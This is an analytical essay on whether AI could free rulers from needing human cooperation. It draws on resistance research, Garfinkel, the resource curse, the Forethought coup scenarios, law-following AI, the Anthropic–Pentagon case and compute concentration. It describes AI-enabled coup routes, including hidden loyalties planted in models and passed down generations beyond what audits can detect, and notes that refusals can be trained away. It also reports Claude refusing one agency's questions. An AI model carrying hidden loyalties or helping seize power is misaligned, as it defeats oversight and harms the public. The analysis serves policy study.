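In the sixteenth century the French writer Étienne de La Boétie asked how one man could rule millions who were each as strong as he was. He answered that the ruler's subjects gave him his power by serving him and could end it by stopping. He argued that they rarely stop because many of them profit from the tyranny. Five or six people profit from being close to the tyrant, they look after six hundred others who profit under them, and those six hundred look after six thousand more.

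The American political scientist Gene Sharp turned this idea into a strategy in 1973. He argued that everything a ruler relies on, from money to the ability to punish, depends on other people's obedience, and he listed 198 nonviolent ways to withdraw it.

Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan compared nonviolent and violent resistance in 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006 that tried to bring down a government, expel an occupier or secede. Nonviolent campaigns succeeded 53% of the time and violent ones 26%. The nonviolent campaigns had about 200,000 participants on average, four times as many as the violent ones.

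Defections seem to matter a great deal to whether nonviolent campaigns succeed. In 2008 Chenoweth and Stephan estimated that a campaign was 46 times as likely to succeed if members of the security forces defected. This must refer to odds, because 46 times even a 3% chance is more than 100%. A campaign with a 20% chance of success without defections (odds of 1:4) would have a 92% chance with them (46:4). But soldiers also tend to desert governments that are already losing, so defections probably cause less of the success than this figure suggests.

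Refusal has to spread to be effective. In 1989 General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing. His superiors removed him, and the troops entered the city without him.

Rulers have also found ways to depend less on their own people. Bahrain's monarchy recruited many of its police from Sunni Muslims abroad, who had few ties to the country's Shia majority. When a very large share of the population protested in 2011, the police stayed loyal, and Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates sent reinforcements. Nonviolent campaigns have become less successful elsewhere too, even without robot armies to suppress them. By Chenoweth's count, only about a third of those in the 2010s succeeded.

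### Garfinkel's argument about democracy

In 2021 Ben Garfinkel argued that democracy might be a passing fad. His argument is roughly as follows.

1. Nearly all states were dictatorships for about 5,000 years. Democracy has been common for only about two centuries, and trends of that length have often reversed, as democracy did in ancient Greece.
2. Elites resist democracy because it subjects them to policies that ordinary people choose. They give way when they fear those policies less or fear revolt more. Garfinkel takes this theory from the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson.
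3. Industrialisation changed both fears. Peasants can divide up a confiscated estate, but nobody can usefully divide a car factory, and its owner can threaten to build the next one elsewhere. Industrialists also profit from tax-funded schools. Meanwhile, cities made it easier to gather a crowd, and mass armies gave commoners weapons and a chance to bargain over conscription.
4. Machines will eventually do nearly all work more cheaply than people, so human labour will lose nearly all its value.
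5. Strikes and draft resistance will then threaten nobody, and automated forces may be able to suppress protests.
6. Elites will also have more to lose from democracy. Many people will live on welfare payments, redistribution will do less damage to production, and the rich will find it hard to claim that they earned their wealth.
7. Democracy will therefore probably become much rarer.

Garfinkel estimated about an 80% chance that, if people and states still exist in a thousand years, a substantially smaller share of people will live under democracy than today.

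The historical premise is the easiest to attack. Garfinkel himself points out that Christianity, Islam and the state have all lasted far longer than two centuries, and nobody has a proper list of social trends from which to calculate how often such trends reverse.

The theory about elites has better support, though the evidence is stronger for conscription than for revolt. In *Tearing at the Seams?*, a review of research on why democracies arise and last, von Knebel (2026) finds little correlation worldwide between heavily armed citizens and democracy, and he doubts that elites conceded the vote mainly because they feared for their lives. But European countries passed most of their universal suffrage laws around major wars, when governments needed soldiers and taxes. If he is right, an army that needs few people would remove one of the main historical reasons for extending the vote.

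The theory also has many exceptions. India became a democracy while most of its people were poor farmers, and the Soviet Union industrialised without becoming one. Ideas, colonial history and luck matter too. Garfinkel accepts that the theory leaves much unexplained, so it supports his conclusion that democracy is at risk better than it supports any particular estimate of that risk.

The argument depends mostly on its fourth premise, and it is much weaker if machines do most work but not nearly all of it.

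### The analogy with oil states

Some governments live largely on income that their people do not produce. Political scientists call these countries rentier states, and call their tendency to neglect their people the resource curse. Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine's *The Intelligence Curse* (2025) uses them to predict the effects of AI. Drago and Laine argue that governments and companies invest in people because people bring in taxes and profits or can threaten their hold on power. Good schools bring little return to a government funded by oil, and would bring little to one funded by AI companies. The AI-funded government would also not need people to run its army or offices.

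Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their money. In 2022, corporate taxes made up an average of 11.5% of revenue in OECD countries, a group of mostly rich economies. Oil supplies about 30% of state revenue in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia. If a typical rich country began to get a similar share of its revenue from AI companies, they would take it as a sign that the "intelligence curse" had begun.

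The statistical evidence on whether oil hinders democracy is mixed. In 2001 the political scientist Michael Ross compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that those relying more on oil exports were less democratic, even outside the Middle East. He thought oil money let rulers keep taxes low, buy support and pay for larger security forces. He also thought it let countries grow richer without the education and new kinds of work that usually strengthen demands for democracy.

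Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo disagreed in 2011. They compared each country with its own past, in some cases back to 1800, and found no general tendency for growing dependence on oil or minerals to make a country more authoritarian. Countries that are both oil-rich and autocratic may already have had weak institutions before they found oil.

Ross and Jørgen Juel Andersen replied in 2014 that oil's effect on democracy depends on the period. Foreign companies kept much of the profit from oil until the 1970s, when many producing countries nationalised the industry. They found that oil made transitions to democracy less likely after that. If they are right, the danger depends on who controls the income. A government that owns its country's AI industry, or can tax it as heavily as it likes, would be in a much stronger position than one that has to bargain with AI companies that can move abroad.

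Norway shows that oil money doesn't have to corrupt a government. It was already a stable democracy with capable officials and little corruption when it found oil. Its oil fund is now worth over $1.7 trillion, more than $300,000 per person. Drago and Laine cite a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, which found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but countries that were already fairly democratic did not.

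Autocrats with similar incomes have also treated their people very differently. Oman and Equatorial Guinea both received a little over $8,000 a year per person from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. Oman expanded public services, and deaths among young children fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea the president's circle kept most of the money, and the figure fell only from 263 to 109. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, whom Drago and Laine quote, argue that rulers build welfare states when they face a serious threat of revolt. Oman's sultan had spent his first years in power fighting a rebellion in the south.

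That makes Oman a less reassuring example than it seems, because AI-assisted surveillance and cheap drones could remove the threat that made its ruler generous. The analogy also has limits in the other direction, because oil companies sell to foreign economies full of people who earn wages, while AI companies may be replacing the people who would have bought their products. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper on liability for AI agents, says that who will receive the gains from automation is a hard question that depends on conditions in many markets.

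Norway shows that institutions can restrain a government that depends less on taxes because it has oil revenue. But every oil state has still needed human soldiers, officials and police, so Norway's example isn't evidence of what would restrain a government that could do without them.

### Three routes to an AI-enabled coup

Garfinkel and the resource-curse theorists describe incentives that work over decades. A ruler who no longer needed other people could also seize power in a day. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe three ways to do this in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), which considers AI that outperforms the best human experts at weapons design, strategy, persuasion and hacking.

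In one scenario, a leader replaces staff with AI systems that are openly loyal to him. This could begin innocently, because a head of state is often commander-in-chief and can reasonably argue that military robots should obey him. If war seems close, the army may deploy them before anyone has decided what they should do when his orders conflict with the law. The robots need not replace the whole army, because a few battalions have often been enough for a coup when the others stayed in their barracks.

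AI systems could instead have hidden loyalties, and audits cannot yet rule these out. The head of an AI company is the person most likely to create them. He could tell the company's AI systems to make the next generation loyal to him, and each generation could do the same to its successor. If the armed forces eventually bought military systems from the company, they might be testing for a flaw that someone had introduced years earlier.

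The remaining way is exclusive access to the best AI. A few executives or officials with such access could use the AI to outwit everyone else, hack the army's robots or design weapons that automated factories build in secret. A president could also use it, without deploying soldiers, to win elections, defeat opponents in court one by one and gradually weaken the legislature.

Replacing people with AI can greatly reduce a plotter's risk of exposure. Suppose a coup needs 500 people, and each independently has a 1% chance of exposing it. The chance that nobody does is 0.99^500, or less than 1%. If the plotter needs only 20 people, the chance of this is 82%. A thousand copies of one AI model add very little to the risk, because copies that receive the same order tend to respond in the same way, so nearly all of them will refuse or nearly all will obey.

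Forethought thinks the danger is greatest when one project is far ahead, because nobody else can then check its systems. Several comparable projects could watch one another, but a multipolar world offers less protection than this suggests, because two evenly matched poles may each have only one leading project at home. A foreign rival has no right to inspect an American or Chinese army's robots, and it may not even object to a coup if the new ruler offers it better terms.

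The argument depends on AI that does not yet exist, and *AI-Enabled Coups* presents its coup scenarios as illustrations, without probabilities. But while Garfinkel's argument requires AI that can do nearly all work, these routes to a coup require only that AI replace people in a few critical jobs, so they could become possible long before then.

### How rivalry can make rulers need people less

Charles Tilly described how competition between states forced rulers to bargain with their subjects, but competition could now reduce their need to bargain. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that governments and economies serve people partly because of deliberate controls, such as votes, and partly because they can't run without human work. If AI takes over the work, the controls may weaken too, even if nobody plots to seize power.

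Applied to rival powers, their argument has four steps.

1. AI becomes faster and cheaper than people at fighting, administration and economic planning.
2. A power that hands over more of this work becomes stronger than one that keeps people in charge.
3. Powers that fear being conquered therefore hand over more than their citizens, and perhaps their rulers, would otherwise choose.
4. Each transfer leaves people with less ability to resist the next.

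A state might end up well defended against foreign attack even though its people have lost most of their protection from their own government.

Weapons have changed who holds power before. *The Intelligence Curse* takes an example from MacInnes and colleagues' *Anarchy as Architect* (2024). Bronze was scarce, so only a small elite in chariots could have bronze weapons, and this elite dominated both the battlefield and society. Iron was more plentiful, so states could arm large numbers of infantry, and power became less concentrated. A state that preferred the older arrangement could not safely keep it while its neighbours changed. AI weapons might concentrate power again if a few people with enough compute could field an army.

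The second step is less certain than the others. Human supervision may be only a small disadvantage if people set objectives and approve important decisions instead of steering every drone. Full automation also creates a weakness, because a rival that finds one flaw in software shared by a whole army might disable or capture much of that army at once. Persuading thousands of officers to switch sides that quickly would be much harder. Fear of foreign hackers could therefore give rulers a selfish reason to keep people in the chain of command.

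Rulers may want to automate even when no rival threatens them. Kulveit and colleagues note that AI officials would not build power bases of their own or refuse orders on principle. A leader who wants more obedient staff can use rivalry as a patriotic-sounding excuse to automate.

*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) suggests that each nation might insist on its adversaries keeping human control of their military systems. Rivalry would then give people on both sides some protection. Compliance would be hard to verify, because the same drone can fly with or without an operator's approval, and close inspection would face the trade-off that Coe and Vaynman describe.

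Rivalry could still help in the long run. In an interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi, Hadshar pointed out that Nazi Germany fell partly because rivals conquered it, and the Soviet Union partly because rivals outperformed it. A single world power would have no rivals. She also worried that several powers might use AI to enforce a permanent agreement to divide the world's resources. Each ruler would then be safe from the others and would not need to compete for anyone's loyalty.

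### Would people really lose their leverage?

Many economists expect automation to be slow, which would give people time to adapt. Drago and Laine also expect limits in robotics to hold back the automation of physical work. According to Kulveit and colleagues, about 60% of US national income has gone to labour for over a century, even as electricity and computers spread. But they think AI will be different because earlier machines took over particular tasks, whereas AI may also be able to do the tasks that displaced workers would move into.

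Delaying automation would be valuable because it would give countries time to strengthen their institutions, and Norway benefited from having strong institutions before its oil money arrived. But the order of automation matters at least as much as its speed. If a government automates its police before its farms, farm workers can still strike, but the automated police won't refuse orders to break the strike. The people whose jobs remain may gain leverage for a while. A port that runs on software and ten technicians stops when all ten walk out, but ten people are much easier to bribe or frighten than ten thousand.

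So far, AI has weakened people's ability to hide from a government much more than it has weakened a government's need for them. AISI's cyber tests and the surveillance operations that Anthropic reported suggest that in 2026 machines are replacing informants, analysts and hackers sooner than soldiers. No state is known to have replaced its infantry or riot police with machines, and in Ukraine both armies still need very large numbers of people. Von Knebel expects drones to reduce but not eliminate armies' need for people in the near term. The US armed forces used Claude in operations but were able to begin removing it within months.

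*How to Count AIs* argues that political remedies remain available because humans will still be able to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. Hadshar agrees that countries such as the United States are unlikely to abolish elections, but she imagines a less obvious outcome in which biased AI systems help parties choose candidates, the candidates compete to offer the best handouts, and a small group decides everything else. Voters might be content with this because they would be getting richer.

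Votes have often restrained governments that could have ignored them, but someone has to count the votes and enforce the result. A defeated president leaves partly because he expects officials and soldiers to stop obeying him. He has less reason to leave if those officials and soldiers are machines that answer to him personally.

Much the same is true of ownership. People could hold shares in AI companies, or a public fund could hold shares for them, as Norway's does with its oil wealth. If AI multiplied output by ten, paying workers everything they now earn would take only 6% of the new total, assuming they earn 60% of output today. This low cost is a good reason to think the rich might agree, but it gives nobody a way to make them keep paying, because shares are only worth something if courts and police enforce the owners' rights.

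A more hopeful reply is that free societies are more productive, so a pole that represses its people will fall behind. Acemoglu and colleagues found in 2019 that becoming a democracy raises income per person by about 20% in the long run. Soviet central planners could not process the information that markets handle, and frightened officials sent them false reports. Von Knebel thinks AI could erode these advantages by giving autocrats the information they lacked and doing the inventing that once required free scientists. Research on whether democracies are better at innovation is also mixed. Free societies may well keep an economic edge for now, but that edge would protect people only while their freedom contributed to it.

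### AI that refuses illegal orders

If machines replace the soldiers and officials who might have refused illegal orders, developers could try to make the machines refuse them instead. Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues propose this in *Law-Following AI* (2025). They warn of "AI henchmen", agents that are loyal to their users and willing to break the law for them. They would also bar governments from using agents not designed to refuse illegal orders in the most sensitive jobs.

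Law-following AI would restore some of the restraint that human staff provide. That restraint might be stronger in one respect, because an army of robots running the same law-following model would refuse an illegal order almost unanimously, which no human army does.

But the law is a weak standard against someone who can change it. In 2018 the authorities in Xinjiang amended regional regulations to authorise camps they were already running. In a constitutional crisis, a president and a court may each claim to be acting lawfully, and a model would have to choose between them. Forethought adds that some dangerous acts, such as giving a model a hidden loyalty, may not be illegal.

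Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, goes beyond the law. It asks Claude to think of itself as one of the "many hands" that illegitimate seizures of power have always needed, and to refuse to help with one even if Anthropic asks. To judge legitimacy, Claude is supposed to consider whether someone is gaining power by a fair process, remains accountable and acts openly. These criteria would catch some abuses that a ruler had made lawful, but they also give a company and its model a great deal of discretion over political questions.

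The developer can remove either kind of refusal by retraining the model. Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude should not resist this retraining. The constitution covers only the company's general-access models, not some specialised ones. Anyone who steals a model or downloads an open-weight one can train the refusals away, and a government that builds its own models can leave them out. A statute would stop a company from quietly dropping the rule, but it would not bind a ruler who controls the legislature.

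### Keeping other people involved

Forethought recommends that governments buy military AI from several independent projects, so that no single company can betray them. Whether suppliers could still block repression by refusing to help depends on how many of them the government needs. Suppose there are three, and each independently has an even chance of refusing. A ruler who needs all three would succeed one time in eight. If any one is enough, he would succeed seven times in eight. Buying from several suppliers therefore helps protect a government from a treacherous company, but it does little to restrain an abusive government unless the systems are built to work only together.

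This safeguard disappears if the government awards the next contract to one company, or if companies merge or build their products on the same underlying model.

Courts and legislatures could have access to the same AI as the executive. Otherwise, a president with very capable AI advisers on law and strategy would face judges and opposition parties who have none. Forethought wants representatives of all major parties to know what the best systems can do, and suggests letting courts veto unlawful military orders. An executive could undermine this by classifying the information or delaying access, and a legislative majority loyal to the executive could stop asking for either.

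Governments could also reserve some jobs for people. Forethought tentatively suggests that only human soldiers should put down an uprising at home, and that junior officers should each command a small group of robots, so that a general would need many officers to agree before using all the robots. It also proposes remote off-switches that do not rely on the AI's judgement.

Staffing rules depend on having people who can do the work. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that an organisation may keep the legal right to switch a system off but find it very hard to do so without a workable alternative. It recommends backup systems, people who keep their expertise and tested plans for changing over. A head of state could suspend a staffing rule in an emergency. The rule could also fail without anyone deciding to abolish it, as experienced staff retire and the government sees no reason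 to train others.

AI that makes people more productive without replacing them would protect them in a different way, by keeping rulers dependent on their consent. Drago and Laine want developers to favour technology that keeps ordinary people economically relevant. A nurse or mechanic who can do far more with AI is harder to ignore than one who lives on an allowance. But employers can end this protection without any ruler repealing a law, by choosing full automation once it becomes cheaper, and competition will push them to do so.

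Some of these safeguards work against each other. Hadshar points out that a company might secretly give itself a way to disable its systems if a government abused them. An audit that finds hidden loyalties would find this too. Closer government oversight of AI companies makes a coup by a chief executive less likely, but it could help a president who wants to stage one.

Forethought concedes that a powerful leader could remove many of its proposed safeguards, but thinks they would still help. Some would need another party's agreement to undo. Others would work because many people seize power only when they have an easy chance. The second reason seems right for opportunists, but a ruler who has already decided to stay for good would probably remove the weakest safeguards first and use the extra power against the rest.

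### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the US defence department tested whether an AI company can refuse a powerful government. Anthropic had a contract worth up to $200 million and barred the use of Claude for mass surveillance within the United States or for fully autonomous lethal weapons. The department insisted on being free to use Claude for any lawful purpose, according to Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation* (2026).

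Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth first proposed using the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to provide its technology. Days later he instead declared the company a supply chain risk, and President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products. MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal* reports that Judge Rita Lin saw a contradiction in treating Anthropic first as essential to national security and then as a threat to it.

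Anthropic sued in two courts, which reached different results. On 27 August Lin ruled in California that the designation was illegal retaliation for the company's public criticism. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a parallel exclusion under a different statute. According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the Pentagon could keep removing Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it in defence work, but the rest of the government could still buy it.

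The appeals court accepted that Anthropic meant well but held that this statute did not require a bad motive. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) describes the evidence: Claude had refused to answer questions from researchers at one agency, and Anthropic had objected that a possible operation would break its terms of use. The Pentagon feared that people might die if Claude refused to cooperate during an operation, and the majority found that fear reasonable.

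Anthropic was able to refuse, and one court protected it from part of the punishment. But its refusal could not stop the Pentagon from getting the same help elsewhere, because the Pentagon needed only one willing supplier. Lin herself wrote that the department was "undisputedly free to select the AI vendor of its choice".

The dispute also exposes two problems for law-following AI. The Pentagon was asking for lawful uses, so a model that refused only illegal orders would have complied with much of what it wanted. If a court treats a model's ability to refuse as a security risk, whatever the developer's motives, a government could also use that reasoning to exclude models that refuse illegal orders.

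The Pentagon's position is defensible. Nobody elected Anthropic, and a commander can't plan operations around a tool that might stop working because its maker objects. When one soldier refuses an order, the army can usually carry on without him, but a supplier could withdraw its tool from every unit at once. This makes supplier refusal a powerful check, and one that even a well-intentioned government will want to remove.

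The case is still open. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to reconsider, arguing that the decision puts American companies at risk of punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Varona 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government opposed a rehearing on 18 November (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably grant one, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. If the decision stands, companies that want defence contracts will have a strong reason to drop such limits before negotiating.

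## Roughly equal access to computing power

The Pentagon could manage without Anthropic because other American companies had comparable models and enough chips to run them. Most governments don't have such alternatives. A pole that falls far behind in computing power may be unable to defend its networks, check what its rivals are doing or refuse their terms. Supporters of a multipolar AI world therefore often want access to compute to be roughly equal, but some kinds of access give very little protection.

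### What would have to be equal

A country or company can get computing power in four main ways.

| Kind of access | What it allows | Who could end it |
|---|---|---|
| Using another pole's model | Getting work out of the model, within the developer's rules | The developer or its government, within minutes |
| Renting chips | Training and running one's own models | The data centre's owner, or a government that controls the chips |
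| Owning chips | The same, for as long as the chips last | Suppliers, by refusing replacements or building limits into the chips |
| Controlling chip production | All of this, and a say in who else gets chips | Whoever supplies the machines and materials |

A country does not belong in the third row just because it has chips on its territory. Liu and Turobov (2026), in *AI supply chain country report*, divide the AI supply chain into 137 elements and record both where companies have their headquarters and where the work takes place. Companies based in Switzerland hold nine positions in the chain, but only one is on Swiss soil. Vietnam hosts four, while its own companies hold one. Liu and Turobov stress that neither having a company's headquarters nor hosting its work is enough to give a government control. A government could seize a foreign company's data centre, but it would struggle to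 get replacement chips.

Restraint may not require strictly equal computing power. France has about 290 nuclear warheads and Russia has thousands, yet France plausibly has enough to deter a Russian attack. Some uses of AI may be similar, since a government can search its own software for flaws without owning as many chips as the United States. But if rivals' models keep improving, the amount of computing power needed will keep rising, and a pole that doesn't add more will eventually have too little.

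### Why permission is not independence

Until November 2026, Chinese companies could partly avoid American limits on chip sales by renting chips in data centres in countries such as Malaysia and using them over the internet. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had advised that providing computing capacity fell outside its export rules because the provider shipped nothing to the user, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

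On 15 November, BIS (2026) announced a rule to close this route. Suppliers now need a licence if they know their advanced chips are going to a foreign data centre that will give Chinese companies more than a set amount of computing power. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the rule can also apply to chips already installed, if the data centre later starts serving such customers.

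*Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*, published by ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, puts the limit at only about 760 H100s. That many chips would need more than ten years to perform 10^26 operations at the speeds assumed for the hidden training run. ChinaTalk estimates that in November 2026 chips rented abroad supplied about a fifth of China's compute and about a third of what China could use to train its most advanced models, equivalent to some 1.2 million H100s. Even before the rule came out, Oracle had cancelled a reported five-year lease of 100,000 chips to the Chinese company Tencent after American officials raised concerns.

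Those who use a rival's model are more exposed than those who rent a rival's chips to run their own. A renter who loses access to the chips still has its model and can look for other chips to run it on, but a user who loses access to the rival's model has no model to run elsewhere. The developer may also be able to see the user's requests. A government is therefore unlikely to rely on a rival's model to plan its defence against that rival.

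Europeans learned a similar lesson from satellites. In the early 1970s France and West Germany were building a communications satellite, Symphonie, but had no working rocket to launch it. The United States agreed to launch it only if they did not use it commercially. European governments went on to pay for their own launcher, Ariane.

A supplier that withdraws access loses a customer and frightens others. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about Europe's future, argues that foreign governments and companies will hesitate to cut off a continent that already owns a good share of the world's compute. Chatham House similarly expects that having more suppliers in more countries will make it harder for any one of them to coerce customers who depend on it. Both arguments are reasonable, but they are about customers who have alternatives.

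### The strategy-stealing assumption

The best-known reason to care about shares of resources comes from Paul Christiano's *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019). Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, considers humans competing with AI systems that have different goals. He assumes that for any strategy such an AI could use to influence the long-run future, a group of humans with similar resources has an equivalent strategy that would gain them about as much influence. He means flexible influence, which its holder can use for whatever it later turns out to want. The name comes from game theory, where some proofs show that one player has no winning strategy because the other could copy it.

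The assumption extends to rival powers. Suppose three of them hold 50%, 30% and 20% of the world's resources, or five, three and two of ten equal parts. If the powers can copy the strategy that works best for any one part and use it for every other, all ten parts do equally well and the powers keep their original shares, however clever that strategy is.

Christiano explained in reply to comments that he meant this as an assumption for the sake of argument. The assumption can fail in several ways.

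- **Scale.** Some projects have a minimum size. A power with 20% of the resources cannot train a fifth of a frontier model.
- **Timing.** Whoever moves first may win so much that copying the move later is useless. The computer scientist Wei Dai raised this in his comments on Christiano's essay.
- **Understanding.** A strategy may be secret, or too subtle for the people who would have to copy it, which Dai also thought likely.
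- **Patience.** An actor that spends its resources on living well today will invest less than one that cares only about the future. Christiano thought this might give the patient actor a one-time advantage. Dai replied that even a one-time advantage could cost humanity much of what it might have achieved.
- **Ruthlessness.** A government that is indifferent to its people's deaths can make threats that a more humane one cannot credibly copy.
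- **Mistakes.** Christiano worried that people might simply hand resources to an AI system with other goals because it seemed a good idea at the time.

Scale and timing are the most serious of these for rival AI powers, because both give the larger power more than its proportionate share. Even if the assumption held perfectly, it would only preserve the powers' starting shares. A power with 20% would keep 20%, which protects it only if that is enough to resist the others. It would not protect people whose own government holds the resources.

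### How a lead of two to one can grow

In his December 2025 essay on the balance of power, Buterin blames economies of scale for widening gaps between actors. If an actor with twice the resources of another makes more than twice the progress, it will be slightly more than twice as strong next year, and the effect compounds. He thinks the inefficiency of large organisations and the spread of ideas, products and skilled people to competitors have historically limited such leads.

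A small model shows how much the details matter. Let C be an actor's capability this year, and suppose that next year it will be

2 × C^a.

If a is 1, returns are constant and everyone's capability doubles each year. If a is above 1, returns are increasing and the stronger actor grows faster. The ratio r of the leader's capability to the follower's becomes r^a after one year. A ratio of 2:1 therefore stays at 2:1 when a is 1, but rises to about 2.14:1 when a is 1.1.

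Diffusion can then be added. Suppose that after each year's growth the follower learns enough from the leader to close a share d of the gap between them. The new ratio is

r^a / (1 + d(r^a − 1)).

| Assumptions | Start | After 5 years | After 10 years | After 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant returns, no diffusion | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Increasing returns (a = 1.1), no diffusion | 2 | 3.1 | 6.0 | 106 |
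| Increasing returns, follower closes 5% of the gap a year | 2 | 2.1 | 2.3 | 2.5 |
| Increasing returns, follower closes 10% of the gap a year | 2 | 1.7 | 1.5 | 1.4 |

Without diffusion, a barely noticeable advantage grows into overwhelming superiority within twenty years. If the follower closes 5% of the gap each year, the leader's advantage eventually levels off at a little under 3:1, because a follower has more to copy when it is further behind. If the follower closes more than about 9% a year, it eventually draws level. With stronger increasing returns (a = 1.5), it would have to close more than a third of the gap each year to draw level.

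The numbers are invented, and real capability isn't one quantity. The model also keeps d fixed, although the leader can lower it by keeping secrets, refusing to sell chips or no longer publishing its AI models. Whether a lead keeps growing therefore depends partly on the leader's choices.

### Whether automated AI research makes returns increasing

AI that does AI research could raise *a* considerably, because compute would then provide the researchers as well as run their experiments. A developer with twice as many chips could run twice as many copies of an AI researcher, and if its model were also better, each copy would achieve more. Together, the copies would produce an even better model. Segal thinks that if models become able to improve themselves rapidly, middle powers may never catch up.

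This loop does not produce increasing returns if good ideas become harder to find too quickly. In 2020 the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found that keeping computer chips improving at their traditional pace took more than eighteen times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. If AI research behaves like that, a developer might need enormous numbers of AI researchers just to avoid slowing down.

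Some evidence from 2026 favours increasing returns. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its raw computing capacity grew only 2.6-fold. The supply of potential AI researchers may therefore be growing faster than the number of chips suggests. Revenue also compounds, and China's six leading AI companies earn about a tenth of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, so they have far less to spend on the next generation of chips.

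There is also evidence against a runaway lead. AISI found that open-weight models had moved closer to the best closed models in cyber capability, even though the closed models' developers had much more compute. Hardware also slows the loop. CNAS (2026), an American think tank, calls chip production a binding constraint on the growth of AI compute and notes that new manufacturing capacity takes years to build. AI researchers who need to run large experiments would therefore have to wait for chips. Outsiders also find it hard to judge what is happening inside the companies, as METR found when it reviewed Anthropic's writing on automated AI research.

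So far, there is much stronger evidence of a widening gap in compute than in capability. That could change quickly if AI systems took over most research, because the leader would then benefit from its extra chips in a way it cannot yet.

### Who has the compute now

In May 2025 the United States had about 75% of the world's GPU cluster performance and China 15%, according to Segal. (GPUs are the chips that do most AI work.) A survey of AI supercomputers that Konstantin Pilz and colleagues published that year gives the same percentages, but it covered only a minority of the world's capacity.

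Epoch AI produced newer figures by tracing the chips themselves. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, explains that Epoch AI could do this through customs records because factories in Taiwan package almost all advanced AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that 72% of the AI compute supplied since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips China made itself. That leaves about 18% for everyone else. China received 18% of the chips by number, but many were slower models. Epoch AI's method differs from Pilz's, so the two sets of figures do not show that China's share fell from 15% to 10%.

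Within Epoch AI's own series, the American share of new compute has grown. Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investment newsletter, gives the share as 60% to 63% a year between 2022 and 2024, 72% in 2025 and 78% in the first half of 2026. The United States went from receiving about 1.6 times as much new compute as the rest of the world combined to 3.5 times as much. Export controls and heavy spending by American companies explain at least part of this rise, so it isn't proof of increasing returns.

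Ownership is just as concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. These five companies spent $230 billion on capital investment in the third quarter of 2026, 118% more than a year earlier, according to Understanding AI's *19 charts that explain the state of AI* (2026).

The companies that develop the best-known models often own few of the chips they use. OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic mainly from Amazon and Google, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*. A president who wanted to force either company to comply could therefore put pressure on the companies it rents from.

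Governments outside the United States have tried to catch up in computing power by backing their own data centres, which Nvidia calls "sovereign AI". Sales to such projects made up about 15% of Nvidia's AI sales in 2025. But Epoch AI finds that companies own most of them, so some may be sovereign only in that a government helped to arrange them.

### Chip-making chokepoints and export controls

A country cannot gain equal computing power just by spending more, because the supply of chips is limited and a few companies control it. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) tracks three scarce inputs: advanced processors, fast memory, and the packaging that joins them into a working unit. A shortage of any one delays the finished chip. When production is at its limit, a newcomer has to outbid companies that are already spending hundreds of billions of dollars.

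China is trying to build its own supply of AI chips. In April 2026 Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* reported that Huawei had overtaken Nvidia as the main source of AI compute in China, at least by the chips' rated speed. Tighter American controls had by then paused official sales of Nvidia's chips there. But Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. Without foreign memory chips, its share could be about 1% by 2028. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest.

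American policy is meant to keep access to computing power unequal. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, argues that refusing to sell China powerful chips is the best way to maximise the American lead in the short term. Some object that Huawei would then take over the market, but IFP replies that limits on chip-making equipment prevent Huawei from producing at scale.

Smugglers still get chips past the controls, however. Epoch AI estimated in April 2026 that they had moved chips equivalent to between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100s into China by the end of 2025. Its middle estimate, 660,000, would be roughly a third of China's total. The new rule on rented chips may also have gaps. ChinaTalk notes that it exempts systems that only recommend things such as videos. That exemption could matter in Johor, Malaysia, where a single customer, probably TikTok's owner ByteDance, provides 69%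 of the revenue of the company that runs the two largest sites. The rule also does not yet cover Chinese companies that rent chips inside the United States.

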